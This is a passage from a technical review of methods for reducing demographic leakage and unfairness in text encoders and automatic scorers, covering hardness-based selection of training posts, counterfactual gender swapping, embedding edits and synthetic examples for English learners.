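where $t$ is the label. A post about a deadline scores 0.8 if four of its five nearest neighbours are about course content. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier (2014), in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, used this measure to explain why some items are hard. They ran nine learning algorithms on more than 190,000 items, and at least half of the algorithms misclassified 17.5% of them. Overlap between classes was a principal cause.

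Sha and colleagues set $k$ to 5 and measured distances between the embeddings of the unaltered BERT. They then compared the two groups using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If $P(v)$ and $Q(v)$ are the shares of each group's posts with hardness $v$, and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, the distance is

$$H = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log_2\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}} .$$

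The hardness bias $H$ is 0 when the groups have the same mix of easy and hard posts and 1 when their mixes do not overlap. For example, if 80% of one group's posts score 0 and 20% score 0.2, while the other group's shares are 60% and 40%, $H$ is about 0.19. The researchers added posts to the seed set one at a time and kept a post only if it lowered $H$.

Equal numbers do not remove hardness bias. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) similarly reports that classifiers did worse on some classes than on others even when the dataset was balanced, and that resampling by hardness narrowed the gap. In the forum study, however, hardness concerns the type of post, while the models trained on the seed set predict the writer's group. The researchers did not try the method without the hardness step, so it is unclear how much that step helped.

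### Choosing the posts

Sha and colleagues borrowed three selection methods from active learning, where a model is used to choose which examples a person should label next. Active learning favours examples that the model classifies with low certainty, because their labels would improve it the most. The study instead treated uncertainty as a sign that a post reveals little about its writer.

- Least-confident selection trains one logistic regression and takes the posts whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
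- Committee selection trains ten logistic regressions on random parts of the seed set and takes the posts on which they disagree.
- Learned selection trains a random forest to predict how much each post would reduce the classifier's errors, and takes the posts with the highest predictions.

These methods can choose quite different posts. If all ten classifiers give a post a probability of 0.52, least-confident selection would take it, but committee selection would not, because all ten predict the same label. If five classifiers give a post 0.9 and the other five give it 0.1, committee selection would take it. Such a post may contain many clues that the classifiers have learned, from a small seed set, to associate with opposite labels.

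Each round of extra training used 5% of the pool, or 10,697 posts. Each group's share of these posts was proportional to the other group's downstream accuracy, so more posts came from the group with less accurate predictions. With accuracies of 90% for first-language speakers and 84% for second-language speakers, the next round would include about 5,530 posts by second-language speakers and 5,160 by first-language speakers. This is nearly an even split, so the method differs from simple balancing mainly in which posts it picks.

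The researchers ran up to six rounds, which used 30% of the pool, and kept the version of BERT that gave the fairest downstream predictions. The classifiers that chose the posts always used the original BERT's embeddings, so the ranking of posts probably stayed much the same, and each round of least-confident selection took posts that revealed slightly more about their writers than the last. This may be why leakage was lowest after three or four rounds.

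### Results

The study had two controls. One continued BERT's training on randomly chosen posts, and the other used equal numbers of posts from each group. The table gives the AUC of the probe and the downstream model, and the ABROCA of the downstream model. The researchers ran the first-language and gender experiments separately.

| Posts used for extra training | Rounds | First language: probe | Downstream | ABROCA | Gender: probe | Downstream | ABROCA |
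|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.686 | 0.869 | 0.086 | 0.591 | 0.882 | 0.057 |
| Random | 1 | 0.692 | 0.876 | 0.098 | 0.611 | 0.892 | 0.089 |
| Equal numbers | 1 | 0.670 | 0.883 | 0.079 | 0.595 | 0.889 | 0.066 |
| Committee | 1 | 0.591 | 0.879 | 0.105 | 0.559 | 0.889 | 0.059 |
| Learned | 1 | 0.589 | 0.876 | 0.069 | 0.552 | 0.898 | 0.055 |
| Least-confident | 1 | 0.573 | 0.878 | 0.055 | 0.558 | 0.891 | 0.047 |
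| Random | Up to 6 | 0.688 | 0.889 | 0.112 | 0.588 | 0.895 | 0.072 |
| Equal numbers | Up to 6 | 0.621 | 0.889 | 0.095 | 0.561 | 0.889 | 0.066 |
| Least-confident | Up to 6 | 0.525 | 0.891 | 0.041 | 0.534 | 0.899 | 0.031 |

The fall in leakage is the most convincing result. With least-confident selection, the probe's AUC for first language fell from 0.686 to 0.525. That removed 87% of its advantage over guessing, and the figure for gender was 63%. Retraining on random posts left the AUC for first language at 0.688, so the fall came from the choice of posts and not from extra training. The probe's test set had about 2,250 posts, so an AUC with no signal would have a standard deviation of about 0.012, and a fall of 0.161 is far too large to be luck. Some signal probably remains, because 0.525 is still two standard deviations above chance.

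The selection contributed little to the gain in accuracy. In the first-language experiment, the downstream AUC rose from 0.869 to 0.891 with least-confident selection and to 0.889 with random posts, so almost any additional forum text seems to have helped BERT. The unaltered BERT scored 0.869 in that experiment but 0.882 in the gender experiment, although the downstream task was the same. The researchers presumably used different posts for training and testing in the two experiments, and that alone moved the AUC by more than half of the reported gain.

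Least-confident selection improved fairness most, lowering ABROCA from 0.086 to 0.041 for first language and from 0.057 to 0.031 for gender. Sha and colleagues conclude that reducing what an encoder reveals about protected attributes can greatly improve downstream fairness.

### Less leakage without more fairness

Several rows of the table do not fit that conclusion. Six rounds with equal numbers lowered the probe's AUC for first language from 0.686 to 0.621, but ABROCA rose from 0.086 to 0.095. One round of committee selection lowered the AUC to 0.591, and ABROCA rose to 0.105. Learned selection left almost the same leakage as committee selection (an AUC of 0.589), but its ABROCA was only 0.069. For gender, ABROCA also rose slightly in both cases where equal numbers or committee selection reduced leakage.

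Across all nine rows, the probe's AUC and ABROCA tended to fall together, with a correlation of 0.72 for first language and 0.84 for gender. But the correlation for first language drops to 0.26 without the two rows for least-confident selection.

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) studied this relationship in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* They trained small networks on frozen embeddings to judge the sentiment of tweets and predict professions from biographies, and tried seven ways of reducing bias. They measured leakage by how often another neural network could recover the writer's dialect group or the subject's gender. Their fairness score is 100 minus the typical gap, in percentage points, between the groups' rates of correct predictions for each label. The table shows four of the seven methods.

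| Method | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| Resampling the training data during training | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Telling the network each person's group | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Training against three adversaries | 90.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Contrastive training that mixes the groups | 88.1 | 54.2 | 84.3 | 76.3 |

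Resampling made the predictions much fairer on tweets without reducing leakage, and even a network that received the group as an input became fairer. On the biographies, contrastive training cut leakage by 22 points while fairness fell slightly. The correlation between low leakage and fairness was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies. These correlations are rough because they rest on only five families of methods, but the individual comparisons are clear enough, since Shen and colleagues ran each method five times and used large test sets of 8,000 tweets and 99,000 biographies. They did not retrain the encoder, so their results show that leakage and fairness can change independently, but not how often this would happen after the kind of retraining that Sha and colleagues tried.

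### How much the fairness results can bear

The forum study's fairness figures are less certain than its leakage figures. The downstream model's test set had only about 640 posts, a fifth of the 3,203 that remained after the researchers set aside 500 to monitor bias during training, and the table has no confidence intervals. ABROCA is never negative, so chance differences raise it even when a model treats both groups alike. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) simulated models with an AUC of 0.8 for both groups. The median ABROCA was still 0.04 with 500 test cases and 0.03 with 1,000. The forum model had a higher AUC, which reduces the noise somewhat, but the best scores of 0.041 and 0.031 are still close to what a perfectly fair model might get.

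This makes it hard to tell how much fairness improved. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, calculated that with 1,000 test cases, a statistical test had the usual target of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in ABROCA only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. The chance was lower when the groups or labels were unequal in size, as they were in the forum data. ABROCA also depends on the downstream model's training data. On the same 3,703 posts, Sha, Raković and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Class Balancing Techniques to Alleviate Algorithmic Bias for Predictive Tasks*, got ABROCA values for gender from 0.055 to 0.084 by changing only how they balanced the training data.

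The same noise weakens the evidence that leakage and fairness diverged in the forum study. The rise from 0.086 to 0.095 with equal numbers could easily be due to chance, as could the rise to 0.105 with committee selection. The overall pattern for least-confident selection stands out more, with the lowest ABROCA for both attributes after one round and again after up to six.

Choosing the final model for its fairness adds a further problem, because the lowest of six noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. This would not matter if the researchers chose the model with the separate 500 posts and then reported its score on the test set, but it is unclear from their description whether they did. It is also unclear whether they chose the controls' final models in the same way. The ABROCA for first language with equal numbers was 0.079 after one round and 0.095 after up to six. If the researchers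 had kept the fairest of the six versions on the test posts, the second figure should not have been higher than the first. If they chose among versions only for least-confident selection, the comparison is biased towards that method.

Even if fairness did improve, lower leakage may not have been the cause. The method also gave more training posts to the group with less accurate predictions, which could have helped that group directly. The chosen posts may also have differed in topic or length. The researchers did not apply the quotas to randomly chosen posts or select neutral posts without quotas, and they would have needed both comparisons to separate these explanations.

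### What the probe could miss

The study used only a linear probe, and least-confident selection also relied on a linear classifier. The method therefore targeted the kind of signal that the probe could detect, and a nonlinear probe might have found more. In the tweet experiment by Shen and colleagues, one method repeatedly removed the directions that a linear classifier would use, yet a neural network's success rate fell only from 87.9% to 86.7%.

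The forum study also split the probe's posts at random, with no mention of keeping each student's posts together, so the original AUC of 0.686 may be too high, as Elazar and Goldberg's gender and age results may be. Part of the fall in AUC could then have occurred because the retrained encoder recorded less about individual students' habits, rather than less about their first language in general. The probe's posts also had no content labels, so the study could not measure conditional leakage.

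### Other encoders and other universities

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer encoder or with another university's posts. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only BERT and one dataset, and treated gender and first language separately. A university that wanted to hide both would need one encoder trained to hide both, which Sha and colleagues did not try. It would also need to know which group every writer in the pool belongs to, because the quotas depend on it.

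Newer encoders still have the problem that the method is meant to solve. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) found substantial gender information in all the embedding models it tested, and removing explicit gender cues from the biographies did not fully eliminate it. But the method may not transfer easily to newer encoders. Further training to predict hidden words could undo part of an encoder's contrastive training, and repeating the contrastive training could bring back cues to the writer.

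The closest recent work that continues an encoder's training is *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), which used BERT-type encoders and news sentences. It paired each sentence with a copy in which the gendered words were swapped, rather than searching for texts that reveal little about gender.

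## Rewriting texts to swap the attribute

Sha and colleagues chose which forum posts to train on without editing them. In counterfactual data augmentation, developers edit the texts they have, changing the cues to a demographic attribute and keeping the rest. If the training data contain both "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse", a model is less likely to associate nursing with women.

### Swapping the gender in one sentence

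Suppose a developer is training a model to predict people's professions from short biographies, and a programmer's biography reads, "Maria, a mother of two, taught herself to code, and her sister hired her."

The developer first finds the cues to Maria's gender, which are her name, "mother", "herself" and the two uses of "her". "Sister" is also gendered, but it describes someone else.

The next step is to replace the cues. "Maria" becomes "Daniel", "mother" becomes "father" and "herself" becomes "himself". "Her" becomes "his" before a noun and "him" after a verb, so the program has to tell the two uses apart. A simple program that swaps every gendered word also changes "sister" to "brother". One that tracks who each word refers to can leave "sister" unchanged, which gives "Daniel, a father of two, taught himself to code, and his sister hired him."

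The edited sentence may need grammatical repairs. This one needs none, but replacing "she" with the gender-neutral "they" in "she writes" also means changing the verb to "write". Spanish needs more repairs because adjectives have to agree with nouns.

Finally, the developer labels both versions "programmer" and trains on them. Some developers instead replace the original with the edited version, which keeps the dataset the same size.

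### Where word lists go wrong

The earliest methods used dictionaries of word pairs, and these still make obvious errors. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) tested a well-known dictionary method on biographies. It turned a "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into a "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy", because "bachelor" and "master" have two meanings. It also changed Laura to Anthony and "her passion" to "his passion" but left "teaching herself", because the dictionary did not contain "herself". It changed a beauty queen into a man but kept the title Miss Earth.

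Race is even harder to swap. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) note in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* that earlier researchers left "Black" and "white" out of their lists because the words often just describe colours.

Missed words affect leakage as well as style. If the dictionary omits "herself", every woman's biography with that word still contains an explicit cue to the original gender after it is rewritten to be about a man.

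### Rewriters that learn from examples

Qian and colleagues trained a language model to do the editing. They paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite passages from books, Wikipedia and language-understanding datasets, producing 98,583 pairs of original and edited texts. About 70% of the edits changed gender, 15% race or ethnicity and 15% age. The model takes a passage, a word in it that refers to a person, and a target attribute, then changes every reference to that person to match. In a passage about Queen Victoria's quarrels with her mother, it changed Victoria to King Victor, changed the pronouns to match throughout, and left the mother a woman.

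On a test set of human rewrites, the trained rewriter scored 86.7 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases, compared with 80.6 and 72.3 for two rule-based tools. Given "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", one of those tools wrote "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek" and the other changed nothing. The trained rewriter still made mistakes, such as writing "A" before "Asian".

*FairFlow* avoids the cost of human examples. The user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he", and the method then works in four steps:

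1. A classifier trained on embeddings of those two words finds other gendered words in Wikipedia.
2. A second network rearranges each word's embedding so that a few of its numbers hold the gender. It replaces them with the other gender's average and converts the result back to find the counterpart word.
3. The method swaps words in ordinary texts using the resulting dictionary. One language model flags words that look out of place, and another fills in better ones.
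4. A final language model learns to rewrite texts from these corrected pairs.

Tokpo and Calders measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. On biographies, perplexity was 39.9 for *FairFlow*, 43.5 for the dictionary method and 41.0 for the unedited texts. On online comments, however, *FairFlow* changed the gender in 71% of cases, according to a classifier, compared with 79% for the dictionary method.

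General-purpose language models can also do the rewriting. Tokpo and Calders found that ChatGPT rewrote texts well without training examples, although it tended to skip some names, especially those of public figures. A small Llama model changed "converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism" into a conversion from Islam to Islam. These were 2024 models, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors.

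Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, had ChatGPT and Gemini write male, female and neutral versions of about 43,000 news passages. Ten times, they checked the results by counting gendered words, corrected some of the worst errors by hand and added the corrections to the instructions. About one in six sets of three versions still failed the check, and one female version calls Néstor Kirchner, a former president of Argentina, "her wife".

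### What swapping does to leakage

Most studies of swapped text measure how strongly a model associates groups with stereotypes, not leakage. Qian and colleagues rewrote RoBERTa's training text and trained the encoder on it from scratch. One test compared the likelihoods the model assigned to sentences that differed only in a descriptive term. With 16 gigabytes of training text, rewriting lowered the share of gender-term pairs with significantly different likelihoods from 36.1% to 19.9%. With 160 gigabytes, that share fell only from 40.6% to 35.7%, and the share for age terms rose from 36.4% to 41.7%. Qian and colleagues did not train a probe, so the results don't show whether gender became harder to predict from the embeddings.

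Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) measured both in *How Far Can It Go?*. They compared ordinary versions of the encoders BERT-large and ALBERT-large with versions trained on swapped text and versions altered by two other methods. Context-debias retrains the encoder to make the embeddings of words such as "nurse" and "engineer" perpendicular to those of gendered words. Sent-debias subtracts the main gender directions from the encoder's output without changing the encoder.

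Their probe learned to classify words such as "king" and "aunt" as male or female from each word's embedding in a sentence. They then tested it on gendered words that were not in its training data and on stereotypically male or female words in sentences that contained no gendered word. If "nurse" has no association with gender in the embeddings, the probe has no basis for classifying it as male or female.

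| Encoder | BERT: gendered words | BERT: stereotyped words | ALBERT: gendered words | ALBERT: stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Trained on swapped text | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Context-debias | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Sent-debias | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The gender of explicitly gendered words remained almost perfectly readable after training on swapped text. This is expected because swapped texts still contain "she" and "he", and an encoder must record the gender of "she" to predict the missing word in "she taught ___ to code". Swapping can break the link between gender and nursing, but it does not train the encoder to stop recording gender.

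For stereotyped words, the effect depended on the encoder. The probe's accuracy fell by only 3 points with BERT but by 20 points, to 0.63, with ALBERT. That score may be close to guessing, although Tokpo and colleagues treat 0.5 as the ideal. Their lists contain 30 different male stereotypes and 21 female ones, so a probe that always answered "male" would score 0.59 if every word counted equally.

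The usual stereotype scores did not predict how much the probe's accuracy would fall. One score compares the probabilities the encoder assigns to "he" and "she" in sentences such as "___ is a doctor". Training on swapped text lowered this score by 69% for BERT, where the probe's accuracy hardly changed, and by only 25% for ALBERT, where the probe's accuracy fell a lot. Another score, which measures whether stereotyped words lie closer to male or to female words, fell by about 32% for both encoders.

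Sent-debias weakened the signal in BERT's embeddings without hiding it from the probe. The average distance of the probe's predicted probabilities from 0.5 fell from 0.20 to 0.02, but its accuracy fell by only 2 points. A downstream model can still use a signal this faint by giving it a large weight.

#### Equal distances do not hide gender

Deng and colleagues used their rewritten texts to retrain BERT and RoBERTa with a different target. For each passage, the male and female versions should lie equally far from the neutral one:

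$$\|f(s_m)-f(s_n)\| = \|f(s_f)-f(s_n)\| ,$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $s_m$, $s_f$ and $s_n$ are the male, female and neutral versions. The training loss penalises any difference between the two distances. A second term keeps the neutral version's embedding close to what it was before retraining, so that the encoder remains useful for other tasks.

An encoder can meet this target and still leak gender completely. Suppose the neutral version of a text has the embedding (0, 0), the male version (1, 0) and the female version (−1, 0). The male and female versions are both 1 unit from the neutral one, but the sign of the first coordinate reveals the gender. Deng and colleagues allow this on purpose, because they want the embedding of a text about a father raising a child to record that the parent is a father.

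Retraining BERT with Gemini's rewrites reduced the average difference between the distances from 0.339 to 0.077. Deng and colleagues measured this on the Gemini dataset itself, so it is weak evidence of a similar reduction on other texts. In their two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, male and female texts formed separate clusters before retraining and overlapped afterwards. Such plots discard most of the information in an embedding, so a probe might still separate the groups.

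The language models' rewrites did not beat a word list as consistently as Deng and colleagues suggest. On a test of whether BERT prefers stereotyped sentences about gender, where 50 is ideal, the score fell from 59.7 to 53.5 with a word list, 53.6 with ChatGPT and 54.9 with Gemini. But in a test of bias in search results, the share of male results was on average 0.29 away from one half with the word list, and 0.13 and 0.11 away with the two language models. The original BERT was 0.16 away, so the word list made search less balanced. Deng and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

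### What swapping does to decisions

Tokpo and colleagues then trained the encoders on two downstream tasks, predicting professions from biographies and detecting toxic comments. They also tried adding swapped copies to the downstream training data. The table gives their results for BERT. The first measure for each task is the difference between texts about women and texts about men in how often the model recognised the true profession or wrongly flagged a harmless comment. The second is the average change in the model's predicted probability when the gender cues in a test text are swapped.

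| Encoder | Downstream training data | Biographies: gap | Biographies: change after swap | Comments: gap | Comments: change after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Original | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| Trained on swapped text | Original | 0.132 | 0.047 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| Unaltered | With swapped copies | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Trained on swapped text | With swapped copies | 0.116 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

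Swapping only the encoder's training text barely changed the decisions. Adding swapped copies to the downstream data almost stopped the model from responding to explicit cues, which is what the second measure tests. It narrowed the gap between real men and women in the biographies much less, from 0.135 to 0.122. These gaps varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between test rounds, so that fall may be due to chance. The gap for comments nearly halved, perhaps because words such as "woman" had made the model more likely to flag a comment.

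Tokpo and Calders found a larger improvement on biographies. They grouped professions into two categories and chose training texts so that women made up only 12% of one category, which made gender words a strong clue to the category. Adding word-list swaps cut the gender gap in recognising members of that category from 0.133 to 0.055. *FairFlow*, which rewrites texts more fluently, cut it to 0.057, so it made the model no fairer than word-list swaps did in this test.

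Qian and colleagues score a model by the share of its predictions that change when their rewriter edits the input. Training RoBERTa for downstream tasks on rewritten texts lowered that share from 4.66% to 3.23% on average. But the same rewriter produced the training texts and the test edits, so the test can detect only the cues that the rewriter changes. A model with a low score may still treat groups differently because of other cues.

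### The cues that a swap leaves behind

Suppose a training set has 100 biographies of nurses, 90 of them about women, and 100 of engineers, 90 of them about men. In both professions, 60% of the women's biographies and 20% of the men's mention volunteer work.

| Share of biographies that | Nurses | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| use "she", before swapping | 90% | 10% |
| use "she", after adding swapped copies | 50% | 50% |
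| mention volunteer work, before swapping | 56% | 24% |
| mention volunteer work, after adding swapped copies | 56% | 24% |

After the swap, "she" no longer helps the model tell nurses from engineers. Mentions of volunteer work still do, because the swapped copies keep them. A model can therefore learn that volunteers are more likely to be nurses, and it will misclassify women engineers more often than men engineers. Adding real biographies of women engineers and men nurses would balance both clues.

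Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) acknowledge this flaw in the swapped biographies they used as a standard of comparison in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*. Deleting cues has the same limit, as Feng and colleagues found with their English stories. Averaging a model's predictions over swapped copies of a text has it too.

Swapping also has little to change when the attribute belongs to the writer. A pupil's explanation of a fraction problem rarely states the pupil's gender or first language, so it may contain no name or pronoun to swap. The signal lies in spelling, phrasing and choice of examples, and changing those could alter the quality the score is meant to measure.

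### Turning edited embeddings back into text

Changing the embedding instead of the words can alter the subtler cues, since the embedding already encodes those cues. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, change the gender recorded in a biography's embedding and then generate a new text to match.

GTR-base, a general-purpose encoder, first encodes the biography. The embedding can then be edited with LEACE, which removes the linear gender signal, or with MiMiC, which moves the embeddings of one gender so that their average and covariance match those of the other. MiMiC+ pushes them further in the same direction.

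A language model then writes a first guess at a text that would have the edited embedding. The program encodes the guess and compares the result with the edited embedding, and a second language model revises the text to bring the two closer. Avitan and colleagues repeat this 20 times. The process is imperfect even for unedited embeddings, and it sometimes changes numbers and places.

After MiMiC, five human readers judged 82% of the women's biographies to be about men and 86% of the men's to be about women. After LEACE, which was meant to remove gender, readers judged 66% of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 11%. It is hard to write a text without gender in English, and the generator apparently often used "he".

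The edits changed much more than pronouns. When MiMiC changed men to women, "domestic" and "maternal" became more common, while "enterprise" and "hardware" became less common. The edits often replaced doctors' title "Dr." with "Ms". MiMiC+ turned a male lawyer's biography into one about a woman working in family law and child custody. These changes reveal which subjects the encoder associates with gender, but they also add stereotypes to the new training data. They can also remove evidence for the label, since "Dr." is a good clue that someone is a physician.

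Avitan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on RoBERTa embeddings to predict people's professions. The gap is the typical difference, in percentage points, between how often the classifier correctly predicted men's and women's professions.

| Training data | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4% | 14.3 |
| Biographies regenerated without any edit | 81.5% | 13.7 |
| Biographies with gender cues removed | 85.3% | 11.2 |
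| Original and LEACE versions | 86.6% | 13.0 |
| Original and MiMiC versions | 86.1% | 12.1 |
| Original and MiMiC+ versions | 85.8% | 10.6 |

All three additions narrowed the gap with little or no loss of accuracy, but only MiMiC+ did better than deleting the obvious cues. The comparison did not include ordinary word swaps, so it is unclear how much the subtler edits added. Avitan and colleagues also did not probe for gender.

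Lemberger and Saillenfest skip the conversion to text. They split a BERT embedding into a part that carries the linear gender signal and a remainder, then use regression to predict what the first part would be if a text with the same remainder were about the other gender. They tested this on artificial sentences whose gender they could also swap in the text itself. A mood classifier gave the same answer for the computed embedding as for the swapped sentence in 83% of cases when mood and gender were unrelated in the training data, and in 72% when they were strongly related. The method needs little compute and no rewriter, but it changes only what a linear probe could detect.

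### When edited examples add errors

An attribute swap changes the group and keeps the label, but "counterfactual" training data can also mean texts edited to change the correct label. For example, an annotator edits a sexist tweet as little as possible to make it harmless, and the developer trains on both versions with opposite labels.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested how models trained on such edits handle harmless posts that mention women or minorities. They trained one set of models on the original texts and another on data in which edited texts replaced about half of the originals for hate speech, or a quarter for sexism. They tested both sets on tweets containing gender or identity words and on HateCheck, a collection of deliberately difficult cases. The table gives the results for BERT.

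| Task and test | Harmless posts flagged: original data | Harmless posts flagged: with edits | Harmful posts missed: original data | Harmful posts missed: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

In three of the four tests, the edited data made the model flag more harmless posts and miss fewer harmful ones, so part of the change is just the model flagging more posts overall. For sexism on HateCheck, one error rate rose about as much as the other fell, which suggests that the model became no better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

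Edits to the identity words themselves caused the most problems, particularly on HateCheck. If annotators make sexist tweets harmless by taking out "women", the word then appears mainly in the sexist versions, and the model can learn to treat it as a sign of sexism. Mixing in other kinds of edits, such as adding a negation, reduced the problem. A platform whose model makes this error could remove posts by people describing abuse they have received.

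Attribute swaps avoid this mistake because both versions keep the same label, but that label may be wrong for the rewritten text. Qian and colleagues point out that a hateful post about women may not count as hateful once it is about men, because some definitions of hate speech cover only minoritised groups.

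## Adding synthetic or rebalanced examples for under-represented groups

When texts contain few demographic cues to swap, developers can instead add training examples from the under-represented group. These can be real answers, copies of existing ones, or new ones written by a language model. The aim is usually to stop a scoring model from underrating the group. None of the researchers discussed here checked whether the embeddings revealed less about the writer afterwards.

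### How scarcity leads to lower scores

In the California Science Test, human raters score grade 8 pupils' short answers 0, 1 or 2. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *BRIDGE the Gap* that English learners, pupils whom schools classify as not yet fluent in English, write about 14% of the answers. On a typical question, only 3.8% of their answers get the top score, so top-scoring answers from English learners make up less than 1% of all answers.

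A scorer trains by reducing its average loss $L$ over all $n$ answers. Each training step follows the gradient

$$\nabla L = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\nabla L_g ,$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss for group $g$ and $n_g$ is the number of answers from that group. A group's influence is therefore proportional to its size. Suppose a training set of 1,400 answers includes 8 high-scoring ones by English learners. A change that lowers the loss by 0.01 on each of the other 1,392 answers reduces the total by 13.9, while a change that lowers it by 1 on each of the 8 reduces the total by only 8.

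Most answers in the data with phrasing typical of learners have low scores, so a scorer can lower its average loss by treating that phrasing as a sign of a weak answer. The few good answers with such phrasing have little influence on training, and added examples are meant to increase it.

Wang and colleagues use the term bias amplification for a model that widens the gap between groups beyond the gap in the human scores. They measure it at the top score:

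$$A = (\hat p_N-\hat p_E)-(p_N-p_E) = (FP_N-FP_E)+(FN_E-FN_N) .$$

Here $p$ is the share of a group's answers that raters give the top score, and $\hat p$ is the share that the model gives the top score. $E$ stands for English learners and $N$ for other pupils. $FP$ is the share of a group's answers that the model wrongly raises to the top score, and $FN$ is the share that it wrongly lowers from the top score.

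For example, suppose raters give the top score to 200 of 1,000 answers by other pupils and 40 of 1,000 answers by learners. Among the other pupils, the model wrongly gives the top score to 15 answers and wrongly withholds it from 15, so their rate stays at 20%. Among the learners, it wrongly gives the top score to 4 and withholds it from 12, so their rate falls from 4.0% to 3.2%. The gap widens from 16.0 to 16.8 points, so $A$ is 0.8 points.

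### Evening out the numbers

Before language models could write convincing answers, researchers mostly rebalanced the data they had. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Classifiers of Educational Forum Posts* (2021), Sha, Rakovic and colleagues trained six classifiers on the 3,703 labelled Monash forum posts, then retrained them on equal numbers of posts from each group. ABROCA between first-language groups fell from 0.069 to 0.012 for one classifier that used word counts and similar features, but rose from 0.032 to 0.043 for another. It barely changed for the two neural networks that used BERT embeddings (0.063 to 0.062 and 0.068 to 0.066). The test set had only about 740 posts, so much of the change could be due to chance. Sha and colleagues did not measure leakage or make clear whether BERT stayed frozen.

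A follow-up in 2022, *Leveraging Class Balancing Techniques to Alleviate Algorithmic Bias for Predictive Tasks*, tested eleven ways of balancing men and women in the training data. Some methods delete examples from the larger group. Others, such as SMOTE, create new ones for the smaller group by interpolation. SMOTE takes a real embedding $x$, picks one of its nearest neighbours $x'$ in the same group, and adds the point

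$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u\,(x'-x) ,$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new embedding has no text behind it, so the encoder must have stayed frozen for these methods. On the forum posts, only four of the eleven methods lowered ABROCA for gender, and the best of them cut it from 0.068 to 0.055. Sha and colleagues got larger improvements when they predicted dropout and course results, but those models used records of students' online activity and no text embeddings.

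They did not measure leakage either, but the formula suggests that some would remain. Each new point lies between two embeddings from the same group, so the group's average hardly moves. As long as the two groups' averages differ, a linear probe can still do better than always guessing the same group.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tried balancing on 21 questions from the California test. For each question, they fine-tuned BERT on four equally sized training sets: English language learners only, other pupils only, the natural mix, and half of each. The table gives the medians for the ten questions that had only about 200 learner answers each. The score gap is the difference between other pupils' and learners' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 2.

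| Scores from | Score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.49 | – |
| Model trained on the natural mix | 0.47 | 76% |
| Model trained on half of each | 0.37 | 76% |
| Model trained on learners only | 0.14 | 54% |

Balancing narrowed the gap to well below the gap in the human scores. Training on learners alone narrowed it further by making the model much worse. A model that gave every answer the same score would have no gap, and the learners-only model had no gap on at least one question. Guo and colleagues treat any departure from the human gap as a distortion, including a smaller gap.

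They found no significant distortion on questions with 1,000 or more learner answers. The middle group of questions could not have shown a significant result, because with only five questions their test cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625. The finding is more convincing for questions with about 30,000 learner answers, where the balanced model's median gap was 0.540 and the human median gap was 0.539. They did not measure leakage.

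### BRIDGE: new answers from borrowed content

Rebalancing helps little when a question has only a handful of high-scoring learner answers, because there are so few to copy. Wang and colleagues designed BRIDGE for this case. They assume that an answer's content determines its score, while its phrasing reflects the writer's group. Good content is plentiful in other pupils' answers, and learners' low-scoring answers contain many examples of learner phrasing.

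OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrites the content of a high-scoring answer by another pupil in the phrasing of an English learner. In an invented example, "Metal conducts heat away from your hand faster than wood does" might become "The metal take the heat of the hand more fast than the wood". The new answer enters the training data as a top-scoring answer by a learner.

A second model, a discriminator trained on real and synthetic answers, then estimates the probability that a real student wrote each answer. BRIDGE keeps only the answers with a probability above 0.6. This filter removes text too polished to pass for a student's work, but it does not check whether an answer deserves the top score. Wang and colleagues mention manual spot checks of the synthetic answers but no rescoring by human raters.

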